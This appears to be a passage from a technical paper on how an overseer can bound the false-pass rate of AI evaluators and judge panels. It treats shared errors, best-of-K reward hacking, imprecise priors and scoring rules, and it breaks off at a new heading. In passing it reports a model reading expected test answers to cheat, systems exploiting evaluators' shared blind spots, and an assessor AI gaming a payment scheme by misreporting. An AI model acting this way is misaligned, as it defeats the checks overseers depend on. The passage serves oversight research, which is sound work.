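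*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) reports Josef Chen's proof that correlations between pairs of models can't determine how often all of them fail at once. For example, if three evaluators each have f = 1/6 and their errors are independent in every pair, the probability that all three pass a bad piece could be 1/216, as full independence implies. But it could also be 1/36, in which case the third evaluator adds no protection beyond the other two.

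### Why the scores can't reveal a shared error

Afrin and Shihab explain why studying a panel's own scores doesn't solve this problem. They treat each judge's score for a response as the response's true quality, plus an offset for the prompt, plus an error that depends on the response. In the simplest version, that error is a shared part c, the same for every judge, plus a judge-specific part u. If these parts are independent and there are J judges:

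variance of the panel's average error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J
expected disagreement = Var(u) × (J − 1)/J

Averaging over more judges reduces only the judge-specific part of the error, and disagreement between judges measures only that part. If the shared and judge-specific parts each have a variance of 0.5, one judge's error has a variance of 1 and the average error of four judges has a variance of 0.625. Adding more judges can't bring it below 0.5. A panel can agree closely because its members are accurate or because most of their error is the shared part, c.

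Scores alone can't separate these cases. Suppose a quantity h varies between responses and averages to zero over the possible responses to a prompt. Adding h to the true quality of each response and subtracting it from every judge's error changes the shared error but leaves every score, and so every disagreement between judges, the same. For example, if all the judges give longer answers higher scores, longer answers may be better or the judges may share a bias towards length. The overseer can't tell which by collecting more scores from the same judges or combining them more cleverly, without outside evidence or an assumption about the form of the errors.

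Pass rates in the acceptance example have the same ambiguity. If 90% of the work is good and f = 1/6, one evaluator passes 87.2% of what the system submits. It would pass the same percentage if f were 0 and 91.8% of the work were good. The overseer could calculate f from the pass rate if it knew exactly how much of the work was good, but it would need outside information for that, and an error of two percentage points in that figure would be enough to obscure the difference between the lowest and highest values of f.

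### Correcting for a noisy check

Afrin and Shihab call an outside measure of quality an anchor. A single imperfect anchor is not enough to measure the shared error. When the overseer subtracts the anchor's reading from each judge's score, the anchor's error enters every difference equally, so it looks like an error all the judges share. If the anchor's error is independent of theirs and has variance t, the estimated variance of the panel's average error rises by t, while the disagreement among the judges stays the same.

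Two anchors can correct this. The overseer calculates the panel's error against each anchor and takes the covariance of the two results. If the anchors' errors are independent of each other and of the judges' errors, this covariance equals the panel's own error variance. In a simulation with a true variance of 0.625, Afrin and Shihab increased the anchor noise from 0 to 1. The single-anchor estimate rose from 0.621 to 1.626, while the two-anchor estimate stayed between 0.621 and 0.623.

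The simulation satisfied the independence condition by design. An error that the anchor shares with the judges has the opposite effect to independent noise. If the anchor's error were exactly c, subtracting its reading would remove the shared error from the results, and the panel of four would seem to have an error variance of 0.125 instead of 0.625. Two anchors with this error would give the same wrong answer. Afrin and Shihab therefore recommend anchors that work in different ways, such as an exact test and a separate judge.

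### What happens when a system searches for high scores

Shared errors matter more when the system can choose what to submit. In best-of-K selection, a model produces K responses and the panel's favourite wins. This tends to select responses that the panel overrates. Writing v for a measure of how widely the panel's average error spreads, and assuming that large errors are rare enough, Afrin and Shihab prove that:

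average overstatement of the winner ≤ average prompt offset + √(2v log K)

Going from 2 to 32 responses multiplies the square-root term by about 2.2. A larger panel lowers v, but not below the limit set by the shared error. The proof also covers a system that adapts its later responses to earlier scores, provided that this adaptation doesn't make the panel's errors less well behaved. Afrin and Shihab warn that repeated training against the panel can break this condition.

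They tested small reward models, trained to score responses as people would, and measured errors against a reward model outside the panel. In a preliminary audit with 120 prompts, as K went from 2 to 32, the average largest error among the responses rose from 0.23 to 1.16 with one judge and from 0.17 to 1.02 with two. These and the next figures are in standardised score units.

A larger audit used 200 test prompts and two response-writing models. At K = 32:

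| Model writing the responses | Judges | Overstatement of the winner | Shortfall from the best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 | 1 | 1.19 | 1.80 |
| SmolLM2 | 4 | 0.80 | 1.62 |
| Qwen-0.5B | 1 | 1.27 | 1.72 |
| Qwen-0.5B | 4 | 0.69 | 1.45 |

Four judges were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. They reduced the inflation of the winning score much more than they improved the choice of response. The audit didn't separate the effect of having more judges from the effect of which judges it added.

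A third audit tested every combination of five judges on grade-school maths problems, whose answers can be checked exactly. On 120 test problems with 32 attempts each, averaging all five judges' scores selected a correct answer 10.0% of the time. Choosing the response with the highest minimum score did so 10.8% of the time, a difference of one problem. None of the six rules Afrin and Shihab tried was distinguishable from the plain average on this measure. Five judges beat single judges by 2.8 percentage points on average. However, the scores imply that 44 of the 120 problems had at least one correct attempt, and averaging selected a correct answer for only 12 of them. The model that wrote the answers was very weak, with only about 3% of its attempts correct, so these results may not carry over to capable systems.

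A judge with a good overall record can also perform poorly at this kind of choice. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, found that GPT-5's scores correlated with reference scores at 0.47 across 5,000 prompts, but at only 0.27 among responses to the same prompt. Using GPT-5's scores to choose the best of four responses captured 21% of the gain from perfect selection. The error rates in the overseer's set therefore have to be those for the work that the system selects for submission.

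### What an external check can remove

If the overseer has a reliable outside check that identifies some bad pieces, it can count how often A and B both pass them. This measures the joint false-pass rate directly, without assuming anything about correlation, which comparisons within the panel can't do. Evidence that this rate is below 8.1% would rule out every distribution under which "accept if both pass" loses value, even if neither evaluator was good enough to trust alone.

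Hossain and colleagues needed only about 100 trusted labels to estimate how judges' errors overlapped and choose a voting rule, but a guarantee takes far more data. Afrin and Shihab used 80 pairs of responses to the maths problems to try to certify a limit on the errors that search could exploit. The estimated error variance was typically 0.017, but the allowance for sampling uncertainty was about 0.61, so the certified limit, though valid, ruled nothing out. They estimate that a useful one would take about 100,000 pairs.

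The check also has to be a sound measure of quality. When Yuan and colleagues scored simulated cryptocurrency trading by its results, changing the judge moved the score by only 0.3 points, compared with 28.8 on the retrieval questions. Such outcomes are harder to find for open-ended work. Afrin and Shihab compared two reward models as possible anchors, and their scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on maths problems but −0.21 on open-ended ones. At least one must have been a poor guide to quality on the open-ended prompts, and there was no way to tell which from the scores. Even an exact test fails as an outside check if the system can read the expected answers, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in METR's evaluation.

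A check therefore removes distributions that conflict with its results on the kind of work it covered. It can't remove distributions in which the evaluators and the check share a blind spot, or in which new work exploits a weakness that the tested pieces didn't. For such work, unless the overseer has another reason to limit the overlap between the evaluators' errors, the joint false-pass rate can still be as high as 1/6 and the lowest value of "accept if both pass" is still −0.86.

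## Building the set from a short track record

The upper limit of 1/6 on f has so far been an assumption. The imprecise Dirichlet model, a statistical rule Peter Walley published in 1996, gives the same number for the record on which three ordinary priors disagreed, where the evaluator caught all ten known bad pieces. Dirichlet distributions are priors for tests with any number of possible outcomes. With only two outcomes, such as catching or missing a bad piece, they are the same beta priors as before.

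### From ten catches to one-sixth

Let s be the total number of imaginary observations behind a Beta(a, b) prior, a + b, and let t be the share of them that are misses. If the evaluator then misses k out of n real bad pieces:

mean f = (k + s × t) / (n + s)

A precise Bayesian chooses one value of t. In Walley's model, the overseer fixes s but keeps every t between 0 and 1. The mean is lowest when the imaginary observations are all catches and highest when they are all misses:

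lowest mean f = k / (n + s)
highest mean f = (k + s) / (n + s)

With ten catches, no misses and s = 2, the interval runs from 0 to 2/12, or 1/6.

These limits apply to the mean of f, which is the probability that the evaluator will pass the next bad piece, and not to f itself. The distribution at the upper end of the set has a mean of 1/6 but gives a 43% chance that f is higher than 1/6. Only the mean matters for the decision to accept or decline, so the lowest value of "accept if passed" is still −0.81.

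Before any testing, the interval runs from 0 to 1. The set of all distributions over f gives the same interval, but testing never narrows it. Testing does narrow the interval from Walley's set, because that set contains only beta priors with the same total weight. Statisticians call this starting point near-ignorance. Piatti, Zaffalon and colleagues (2009), in *Limits of Learning about a Categorical Latent Variable under Prior Near-Ignorance*, follow Walley in giving two reasons for wanting it. An ignorant overseer has no grounds for thinking a miss more likely than a catch, and the probability of a miss shouldn't depend on how finely the overseer describes the alternatives. An interval from 0 to 1 meets both requirements, but a uniform prior fails the second. If the overseer splits "catch" into "caught by reading the code" and "caught by running it", the uniform prior's probability of a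 miss drops from 1/2 to 1/3.

### What the overseer assumes by choosing s

Neither requirement settles the value of s, and choosing one involves an assumption about evaluators. Before any testing, every prior in the set with s = 2 gives a probability of at least 2/3 that the evaluator will either pass both of two bad pieces or catch both. With s = 1 the minimum is 3/4, and it falls towards 1/2 as s grows. An overseer who picks a small s therefore assumes that evaluators tend to be either very good or very bad, which is why a few catches lower the upper limit so quickly.

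Troffaes, Walter and Kelly (2013), in *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models*, suggest an easier way to choose s, which is to set it to the number of clean results it would take to halve the analyst's upper estimate. An overseer with s = 2 would halve its upper estimate of f from 1 to 1/2 after two catches, which seems quick for a system that might do a lot of damage.

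Troffaes and his co-authors studied how often several components of a safety system fail together. In their example, 35 of 36 failures involved one component and the other involved two. The analyst had expected 1.5% of failures to involve three components. With s = 2, the estimate for such failures dropped below 0.1%, although 36 failures are too few to show much about an event that rare. They concluded that with s = 2 the estimate changes too fast when a count is zero. They preferred to let s range from 1 to 10 and use the lowest and highest estimates as bounds, which gave an upper bound of about 0.3%.

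A clean record is also a zero count, but an overseer can't simply copy the upper value of s = 10 that Troffaes and colleagues used, because they had prior information that limited t to small values. Without such information, s = 10 gives an upper limit of 1/2 after ten clean catches, and the overseer would need 107 catches before accepting work the evaluator passed. If the overseer had good reason to keep t at or below 1/4, perhaps from the records of similar evaluators, it would need 20 catches with s = 10 and only four with s = 2. Four seems far too few, so the complaint about s = 2 applies mainly when the overseer combines s = 2 with optimistic prior information.

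Without such information, an overseer has one practical reason to choose s = 2, which is that the interval contains the estimates from Jeffreys' prior, the uniform prior and Beta(2, 2) whatever the record. An overseer who thinks any of those priors reasonable therefore doesn't exclude that prior's estimate. With s = 1, the interval after ten catches ends at 1/11 and leaves out the 1/7 that Beta(2, 2) gives.

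This isn't proof that 2 is the right number. A critic who asked why the overseer may draw the line at 1/6 rather than 1/5 is asking, in effect, why s should be 2 rather than 2.5. But the overseer can work out what the choice costs. The worst-case value of "accept if passed" turns positive when the upper limit falls below 0.0855, which after a clean record requires:

n > 10.7 × s

The overseer needs 11 clean catches with s = 1 and 22 with s = 2. Under the uniform prior alone, which belongs to the s = 2 set, ten were enough. With s = 2, one miss raises the total number of test pieces needed from 22 to 34.

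### Limits that don't need a prior

An overseer who distrusts priors can instead look for values of f that would make the record unlikely. The probability of ten straight catches is (1 − f)^10, which falls to 5% when f is 0.26, the one-sided 95% binomial bound. If the overseer repeated the whole test many times, the bound would fall below the true f at most 5% of the time, whatever the true f was. Claiming a 95% probability that f is below 0.26 would require a prior, but the overseer can still build a credal set from the bound by including every distribution that puts all its probability between 0 and 0.26.

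Walley's limit has no such guarantee. An evaluator with a true f just above 1/6 will catch ten pieces in a row about 16% of the time, and the overseer's limit will then be too low. Martin (2021) proves in *Inferential models and the decision-theoretic implications of the validity property* that if a credal set's limits have such a guarantee, the decision maker will rarely rate an action as good when someone with partial knowledge of the truth would rate it as poor. With the binomial bound, the overseer needs 34 catches without a miss before the worst-case value turns positive.

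The overseer can also use a likelihood cut-off, keeping every f that makes the record at least, say, 10% as probable as the best-fitting f does. After a clean record the best fit is f = 0, so the condition is (1 − f)^10 ≥ 0.10, and the upper limit is 0.21. A 5% cut-off gives the binomial bound again, but only because the record is clean. *Credal Learning Theory* (Caprio, Sultana and colleagues, 2024) scales likelihoods in a similar way, dividing by the highest one, to build credal sets from several collections of training data. The overseer has to choose the cut-off, just as it has to choose s.

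### The worst prior that fits a few beliefs

Engineers who certify the software that shuts down a nuclear reactor have a similar problem, because they may have a clean record but no prior that everyone accepts. Peter Bishop, Bev Littlewood and others introduced conservative Bayesian inference for this purpose in 2011. Lorenzo Strigini, Xingyu Zhao and others have developed it since, according to the history in Salako and Zhao (2022), *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*. The assessor states only a few beliefs that the evidence supports, such as a probability that the failure rate is below some target. Many priors fit these beliefs, so the assessor updates all of them on the test record and uses the most pessimistic result.

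Suppose the overseer is 50% sure that f is at most 5% and has no other opinion about it. After ten clean catches, which prior gives the highest mean f? It should put the favourable half of its probability at exactly 5%, the worst rate that the belief allows. The other half is harder to place. If it sits near f = 1, the clean record almost eliminates it, and if it sits just above 5%, it hardly raises the mean. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, derive a formula for the best compromise, which here is 15.9%. The chance of ten catches is 0.599 at the first rate and 0.177 at the second, so:

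highest mean f = (0.599 × 0.05 + 0.177 × 0.159) / (0.599 + 0.177) = 0.075

This is below 0.0855, so the overseer accepts. Seven catches would have been enough. If the overseer had been only 10% sure that f was at most 5%, the highest mean would have been 0.145 and it would have needed 29 catches.

| Construction | Upper limit after ten catches | Lowest value of "accept if passed" | Clean catches needed |
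|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative inference, 50% sure that f ≤ 5% | 0.075 | +0.11 | 7 |
| Imprecise Dirichlet, s = 1 | 0.091 | −0.05 | 11 |
| Conservative inference, 10% sure that f ≤ 5% | 0.145 | −0.59 | 29 |
| Imprecise Dirichlet, s = 2 | 0.167 | −0.81 | 22 |
| Likelihood cut-off at 10% | 0.206 | −1.20 | 26 |
| 95% binomial bound | 0.259 | −1.73 | 34 |

After ten catches, the overseer with a 10% belief has a lower limit than the one using s = 2, but needs more catches before accepting. This is because conservative inference selects a new worst prior for each record. As catches accumulate, the unfavourable part of the prior moves down to rates the record hasn't yet ruled out.

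The worst prior also depends on what the overseer wants to know. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments (2022)* applies the method to the assessor's confidence that a failure rate is below a required limit. If the overseer wants its confidence that f is below the break-even rate, the worst prior puts the unfavourable half just above 0.0855. For the overseer with a 50% belief, ten catches raise this confidence only to 59%, and reaching 95% takes 78 catches. An overseer accepting many small pieces of work can reasonably use the mean, but one who has to certify the evaluator for someone else may need the confidence figure.

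How much more evidence conservative inference needs depends on the assessor's starting beliefs. Salako and Muhammad compared a uniform prior with conservative inference from a few probabilities that agree with that prior. To reach 99% confidence that software would handle its next 46 demands, the uniform prior required 4,602 demands without a failure. Conservative inference required 46,861 in one version, about ten times as many. When the software had failed once, the totals were 9,229 and 52,320. As the assessor specifies the prior in more detail, the worst case approaches the ordinary Bayesian answer.

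A single miss raises the worst-case mean much more when the overseer has stated only one belief. Suppose the overseer who is 50% sure that f is at most 5% sees one miss. A prior that puts that 50% at f = 0 fits the stated belief, but the miss rules out f = 0. All the remaining probability can then lie arbitrarily close to f = 1, so no number of later catches lowers the worst-case mean. Salako and Muhammad defend this result as a sign that the stated beliefs were too weak. To avoid it, the overseer also needs evidence that the evaluator is probably good but not perfect.

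### Ten pieces that count as fewer

All these limits depend on the ten pieces being independent tests. If they were really ten versions of the same bug, an evaluator that caught one would catch them all. The record would then count as one catch, and with s = 2 the upper limit would be 2/3. If they were five pairs of near-duplicates, the upper limit would be 2/7, or about 0.29.

Salako and Zhao extended conservative inference to assessors who doubt that their tests are independent. Sometimes the independence assumption made no difference to the conservative answer. But in some scenarios a record with no failures gave less confidence than one with a few, and if the assessor started with too little confidence, a long run of successes eventually reduced it. This makes sense because an unbroken run could come from tests that repeat each other as well as from reliability, while scattered failures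 are harder to explain by repetition. An overseer with few test pieces should therefore vary the kinds of mistakes in them, even if this means testing fewer pieces in total.

### Work unlike the test pieces

The evaluator may do well on the kinds of bad work in the test and badly on other kinds. Let u be the overseer's upper limit on f for bad pieces like those it tested. Suppose that up to a share ε of the bad pieces ahead could be different, and that the evaluator might pass every one of them. The upper limit on f for all the bad work ahead is then:

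(1 − ε) × u + ε

Statisticians call a set of this form an ε-contaminated set, and Caprio and colleagues use such sets to allow for differences between training and deployment. After ten clean catches with s = 2, setting ε to 5% raises the limit from 0.167 to 0.208 and reduces the lowest value of "accept if passed" from −0.81 to −1.23. A longer record lowers u but does not change ε.

| Share of bad work unlike the test (ε) | Catches needed, s = 1 | Catches needed, s = 2 | Catches needed, binomial bound |
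|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 22 | 34 |
| 2% | 14 | 28 | 44 |
| 5% | 26 | 52 | 79 |
| 8% | 167 | 333 | 500 |
| 8.55% or more | no number is enough | no number is enough | no number is enough |

Once ε is near the break-even rate, it therefore matters much more than the choice of s or of a statistical bound. An overseer who has already run 50 clean tests would often gain more from finding out what kinds of mistakes those tests did not cover than from running another 50 like them.

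Estimating ε is hard because the overseer has to judge how closely future mistakes will resemble past ones, and a new model can suddenly change how similar they are. An automatic test with a good record on less inventive models could have had a much higher f on GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR caught cheating unusually often. A system that chooses what to submit can also deliberately raise ε.

An overseer with separate records for several earlier models doesn't have to merge the records. Caprio and colleagues build one set for each source of data and take the smallest credal set that contains them all. Suppose an evaluator caught all 40 recorded mistakes from one model and all ten from another. With s = 2, merging the records gives an upper limit of 2/52, or 0.038, and the overseer accepts. Keeping them separate gives limits of 0.048 and 0.167. The combined set has the higher limit, so the overseer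 declines.

Merging the records is reasonable if the mistakes that get through don't depend on the model. If they might, the combined set is safer, but it helps only when the new model's mistakes resemble those of the earlier models or some mixture of them. Caprio and colleagues assume that the new data come from a distribution inside the set, which the overseer can't confirm from the old records. The overseer can add an allowance of ε to each record before combining them, but that brings back the problem of choosing ε.

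### When the check on the evaluator can also be wrong

The calculations above assume that the overseer always knows whether the evaluator missed something. With a capable system, the overseer may have to rely on another fallible check, such as a human reviewer. Piatti and colleagues proved that an overseer who starts from near-ignorance may then never learn anything about f.

Suppose the reviewer reports whether the evaluator caught or missed each bad piece and is wrong 1% of the time in either direction, and the overseer knows this. After ten reports of a catch, an overseer with a uniform prior has a mean f of 0.084, compared with 0.083 if the reviewer were infallible, so the reviewer's mistakes hardly matter to this overseer. But for an overseer using the imprecise Dirichlet model, the interval is still 0 to 1 after ten reports, and would be even after a million.

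The cause is a small group of extreme priors. Suppose someone is almost certain that the evaluator misses everything, and allows one chance in 10^22 that it misses nothing. Each report of a catch is 99 times as probable if the evaluator misses nothing as it is if the evaluator misses everything, so ten reports multiply the odds that it misses nothing by 99^10, or about 10^20. This person is still 99% sure that the evaluator misses everything. If the reviewer were infallible, a single report of a catch would prove that the evaluator doesn't miss everything.

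Walley's set includes beta priors that are as close to certainty as you like. However many reports arrive, some of these priors barely move, so the upper limit stays at 1. Priors at the other extreme keep the lower limit at 0. The proof covers any near-ignorance set, provided the reports had some chance of occurring under every possible value of f. Piatti and colleagues give the example of a doctor who starts from near-ignorance and can't learn what proportion of the population is ill from a test that sometimes gives false positives and false negatives.

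Correcting for the reviewer's mistakes only after applying Walley's rule can produce a negative probability. If the overseer applies the rule to the ten reports, the probability that the next report is a miss lies between 0 and 1/6. Adjusting this for the reviewer's 1% error rate gives a lower limit on f of about −1%. Piatti and colleagues found that users of the imprecise Dirichlet model generally ignore mistakes of roughly this kind, and that their results have often been useful in practice.

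The overseer can learn again if some of its information is free of the relevant error. To bring the upper limit below 1, it needs at least one report of a catch from a check that never mistakes a miss for a catch, though the check may still raise false alarms. If one of the ten reports came from such a check, the upper limit would fall from 1 to 0.168, almost the original 1/6.

Alternatively, the overseer can leave out the most extreme priors. Piatti and colleagues say preliminary experiments showed that this restriction makes learning possible, but they worry that any particular cut-off is arbitrary. In this example the exact cut-off hardly matters. Capping t at 0.99 gives an upper limit of 0.167, and capping it at 0.999999 gives 0.169. No sensible overseer needs a prior that ten reports from a 99% accurate reviewer can't shift, so it seems reasonable to leave such priors out in order to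 learn. The cut-off matters more with a worse reviewer, because ten reports from one who is wrong one time in five change the odds by a factor of only about a million.

Neither remedy works if the overseer is mistaken about the reviewer. The calculation requires known error rates, and a reviewer who shares the evaluator's blind spots will report catches that never happened. The overseer can avoid relying on a reviewer by planting the flaws itself, since it then knows which pieces are bad. But planted flaws may be easier to find than the ones a capable system produces. With s = 2, the overseer would need 52 clean catches if 5% of the bad work ahead contained flaws of a kind it hadn't thought to plant. If the share were 10%, no number of planted flaws would be enough.

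## Testing whether a set of reliabilities is well calibrated

The rules for building a set produced upper limits on f between 0.075 and 0.259 from the same ten catches. To learn which rule to trust, an overseer can record each rule's limits and compare them with what happens later.

A forecaster who reports single probabilities is calibrated if events happen as often as the forecasts imply. Among evaluators that the forecaster gives a 10% chance of passing the next bad piece, about 10% should pass it. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) defines a weaker condition for intervals:

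sum of lower limits ≤ number of events ≤ sum of upper limits

Suppose twenty evaluators have each caught ten known bad pieces. One overseer puts each evaluator's chance of missing the next bad piece between 0 and 1, and another puts it between 0 and 1/6. Each evaluator then reviews one more bad piece.

| Report for each evaluator | Misses allowed in twenty tests | If there are two misses | If there are five misses |
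|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0 to 20 | Calibrated | Calibrated |
| 0 to 1/6 | 0 to 3.3 | Calibrated | Not calibrated |

An overseer who reports the interval from 0 to 1 can't fail this test. *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities* (2014) likewise calls the obvious extension of calibration to sets a very weak requirement and defines a stronger one called "sharp" calibration.

How much an overseer loses by using the wider interval depends on the decision. When accepting bad work loses 100, both overseers decline under the maxmin rule, so the extra width makes no difference. If the loss were 50, "accept if passed" would have a worst-case value of +0.02 for the overseer who reports 0 to 1/6 and −4.1 for the other. Only the overseer with the narrower interval would accept, and the other could forgo up to 0.855 per submitted piece.

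Twenty tests are also too few to judge the narrower report. If every evaluator's f were exactly 1/6, the report would be correct, but there would be more than three misses 43% of the time. If every f were 1/4, the report would be wrong but would still pass 23% of the time. The total number of misses can also look right when the interval is wrong for many evaluators. Ten evaluators that miss nothing and ten that miss 30% of bad pieces would produce three misses on average, although the interval is wrong for half of them. To detect such errors, the overseer has to check groups of evaluators separately, and it should choose the groups before seeing the results.

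With much more testing, the overseer could measure each evaluator's f and count how many intervals contain it. Suppose that 18 of the twenty values are at or below 1/6. The wide intervals then cover the truth every time and the narrow ones 90% of the time. One simple way to weigh coverage against width is to add the width to a penalty c for the share of intervals that fail:

score for 0 to 1 = 1
score for 0 to 1/6 = 0.167 + 0.1 × c

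A lower score is better, so the narrower report wins unless c is above 8.3. But the overseer can't determine what c should be from the test results.

### Why intervals have no equivalent of the Brier score

For single probabilities there is a better approach. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the evaluator's true rate is f and the forecast is q:

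expected penalty = (q − f)² + f × (1 − f)

This is lowest only when q equals f. Statisticians call a score with this property strictly proper. If an overseer pays an outside assessor according to such a score, the assessor expects to earn the most by reporting exactly what it believes.

In 2012, Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane proved that no real-valued, continuous score is strictly proper for imprecise forecasts. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler prove a slightly more general version in *Scoring imprecise credences*.

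The idea behind the proof is that an interval has two ends while a penalty is one number. Suppose an assessor reports an interval for the chance that an evaluator passes the next bad piece. The scoring rule assigns each report two penalties, one if the evaluator passes the piece and another if the evaluator catches it. You can move from the interval [0, 1/6] to [1/6, 1/3] by raising either the upper limit first or the lower limit first, and these two routes share only their end points.

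If the penalty for a pass changes smoothly from 0.9 at the start to 0.6 at the end, it must equal 0.75 somewhere along each route, so two different intervals have the same penalty for a pass. One of them must have a penalty for a catch that is no higher than the other's. An assessor who believes the other interval is penalized no more for reporting this one, whatever the evaluator does. Single probabilities avoid the problem because there is only one direct route between two numbers.

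Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025), in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, reach a similar result from the stricter requirement that an honest report do at least as well as any alternative under every distribution in the assessor's set. An assessor who believes 0 to 1 considers both a certain pass and a certain catch possible, so the report "0 to 1" must score at least as well as every other report in both cases. Every other assessor would then lose nothing by reporting 0 to 1, and their honest reports can do as well only if every report gets the same score.

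### Ways around the result

Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler consider giving up continuity, but their proof shows that the score would then have to jump almost everywhere. Allowing infinite penalties doesn't help either. They prefer to drop the requirement that a rational person regard only their own belief state as rational. This makes scores possible again. But if we add a few more mild conditions, such as that adding less accurate probabilities to a set can't improve its score, every remaining score treats an interval as if it were a single number inside it.

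The number could be the midpoint of the reported interval. With two misses in twenty tests, the average Brier penalty would be 0.090 for the overseer who reports 0 to 1/6 and 0.25 for the one who reports 0 to 1. That ranks them sensibly, but a Bayesian who reported exactly 1/12 would also get 0.090. *Assessment, Criticism and Improvement of Imprecise Subjective Probabilities* (2013) similarly converts imprecise assessments for a medical expert system into precise ones before applying the Brier score.

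Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler's theorem draws on work by the philosopher Miriam Schoenfield, who argues that accuracy alone never gives anyone a reason to hold imprecise beliefs instead of precise ones. They agree, and say the reason for imprecision is the quality of the evidence. This is a reasonable defence of having a set, but it doesn't help an overseer who has to pay an assessor to report a set honestly. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler concede that the midpoint score is useless for that purpose.

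Jason Konek argues in *IP Scoring Rules* (2019) that imprecise probability needs a justification based on accuracy. The scores in *Evaluating imprecise forecasts* (2023) average two errors, which are roughly endorsing bets that are in fact undesirable and failing to endorse bets that are desirable. An overseer who reports 0 to 1 endorses almost nothing, and so avoids the first error but often makes the second. These scores penalise width in a more principled way than the constant c does, but someone still has to decide how much each error matters.

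Fröhlich and Williamson (2024) argue in *Scoring Rules and Calibration for Imprecise Probabilities* that we can evaluate an imprecise forecast only if we know what it is for. They score a forecast by the losses of a decision maker who uses it to minimize worst-case expected loss. When the data may come from a set of distributions, as when an evaluator's f changes from one batch of work to the next, they take the highest average loss over that set.

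By this standard, a forecast can get the best possible score and still be badly calibrated. Suppose f really varies between 0 and 1/6, and accepting bad work loses 100. Reports of "0 to 1", "0 to 1/6" and "exactly 1/2" all lead the overseer to decline, so they all get the same score, and no report can do better. But a forecaster that doesn't know which decision its forecast will inform may need to report the whole set. For example, someone considering a ticket that costs 0.10 and pays 1 if the evaluator passes the next bad piece does worst when f = 0, and they couldn't learn from a report of 1/6 that f might be 0.

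Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, in *Elicitation for sets of probabilities and distributions*, keep the ordinary Brier score and ask which single forecasts an assessor would find acceptable under it. If the assessor accepts any forecast that is best under at least one distribution in its set, the acceptable forecasts are exactly the probabilities in the set. A maxmin assessor accepts only the value in its closed interval nearest to 1/2. For the interval from 0 to 1/6 that is 1/6, and for 0 to 1 it is 1/2. An overseer could therefore learn a maxmin assessor's upper limit on f by rewarding it according to the Brier score, provided the limit is below 1/2. This does not reveal the assessor's lower limit, but the acceptance decision depends only on the upper one.

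Singh and colleagues recover both limits by adding a lottery. The overseer tells the assessor in advance that it will draw a random weight w between 0 and 1 after the report, and will score the report as the single number:

(1 − w) × lower limit + w × upper limit

If w were always 1/2, an assessor who believed 0 to 1/6 could report exactly 1/12 and do equally well. With a random w, only the true interval gives the best number for every draw. Singh and colleagues prove that such a score is strictly proper if every weight is possible and if the payment already makes honesty the unique best choice for precise forecasts. The Brier score meets the second condition, but paying the assessor a share of the overseer's profit from the acceptance decision doesn't, because reports of 2% and 5% both lead the overseer to accept.

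The proof also assumes that the assessor applies each weight to its own beliefs when it judges the payment for that draw. An assessor that cares only about its average payment can do better by lying. If w is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, an honest report of 0 to 1 gets an average Brier penalty of 1/3, whether the evaluator passes the piece or catches it, while a report of exactly 1/2 gets a penalty of 1/4 in both cases. The scheme could work for an assessor that accepts the overseer's way of resolving ambiguity, but an overseer shouldn't rely on it to get the truth from an AI system that tries to maximise its reward.

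### Conformal credal regions

An overseer can instead require that its sets contain the truth a stated share of the time. Conformal prediction methods use past cases to build such sets. Caprio, Stutz and colleagues (2024) apply these methods to credal sets in *Conformalized Credal Regions for Classification with Ambiguous Ground Truth*. They study classification problems where people disagree about the right label, so the truth about each item is a distribution over labels.

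The overseer can treat each evaluator as an item, with probability f of passing bad work and 1 − f of catching it. Suppose it has measured f accurately for nineteen evaluators and wants a set for a twentieth. It gives each of the nineteen a score, such as the catch rate 1 − f, and chooses an acceptable failure rate α, say 10%. The cutoff is the score ranked α × (19 + 1) = 2 from the bottom, and the set for the new evaluator contains every distribution that scores at least the cutoff. If the second-highest f was 1/6, the set contains every f from 0 to 1/6. The set is closed and convex because the score is a linear function of the distribution.

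The guarantee is:

probability that the set contains the new evaluator's true distribution ≥ 1 − α

The coverage guarantee holds for any number of past cases and needs no prior, but it requires the twenty evaluators (nineteen past ones and the new one) to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of arrival is equally probable. The new evaluator is then equally likely to have any rank among the twenty, so the chance that it has one of the two highest values of f is at most 2/20. For 99% coverage the overseer would need at least 99 past evaluators; with only nineteen, the method would return the whole interval from 0 to 1.

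This guarantee is an average over the evaluators the overseer might have sampled and the new ones it might meet. If one evaluator in ten checks for security flaws, the sets could be wrong for every one of those and still achieve 90% coverage. The failures also affect the acceptance decision. In the worst case, an evaluator outside the set passes everything, so α raises the highest mean f in the same way as the share ε of unfamiliar work does. With α at 10%, the highest mean is above the break-even rate of 0.0855 however narrow the set is, so a maxmin overseer who allows for failures will never accept on a 90% guarantee alone. With α at 5%, it will accept only if the set's upper limit is below 0.037.

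The set's guarantee also applies only to the quantity measured in the past. When people supply the labels, that quantity is the distribution produced by combining their judgements, and the guarantee assumes that the same people would judge the new item. If they all overlook the same flaw, the set can cover their shared verdict and still be wrong about the work.

Some credal methods lack even this guarantee. In *Credal and Interval Deep Evidential Classifications*, Caprio, Manchingal and Cuzzolin (2025) build sets from several neural networks and assume that the true process lies inside one of the sets. They cite techniques for testing this assumption.

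Conformal methods can also be applied to single answers. In *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration*, Mouzouni (2026) asks an AI system each question several times and has a person check its most frequent answer on 50 to 100 questions. The system's "reliability level" is the number of correct answers divided by one more than the number checked. This level was 94.6% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on a grade-school maths benchmark and 66.5% for the smaller GPT-4.1-nano on the MMLU benchmark.

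By the same formula, an evaluator with ten catches gets 10/11, which leaves 1/11 for f. Walley's model with s = 1 also gives 1/11 as the upper limit for f. Over many repeated tests, the average level won't exceed the true catch rate, but the level from a single test can.

### When the evaluated system changes

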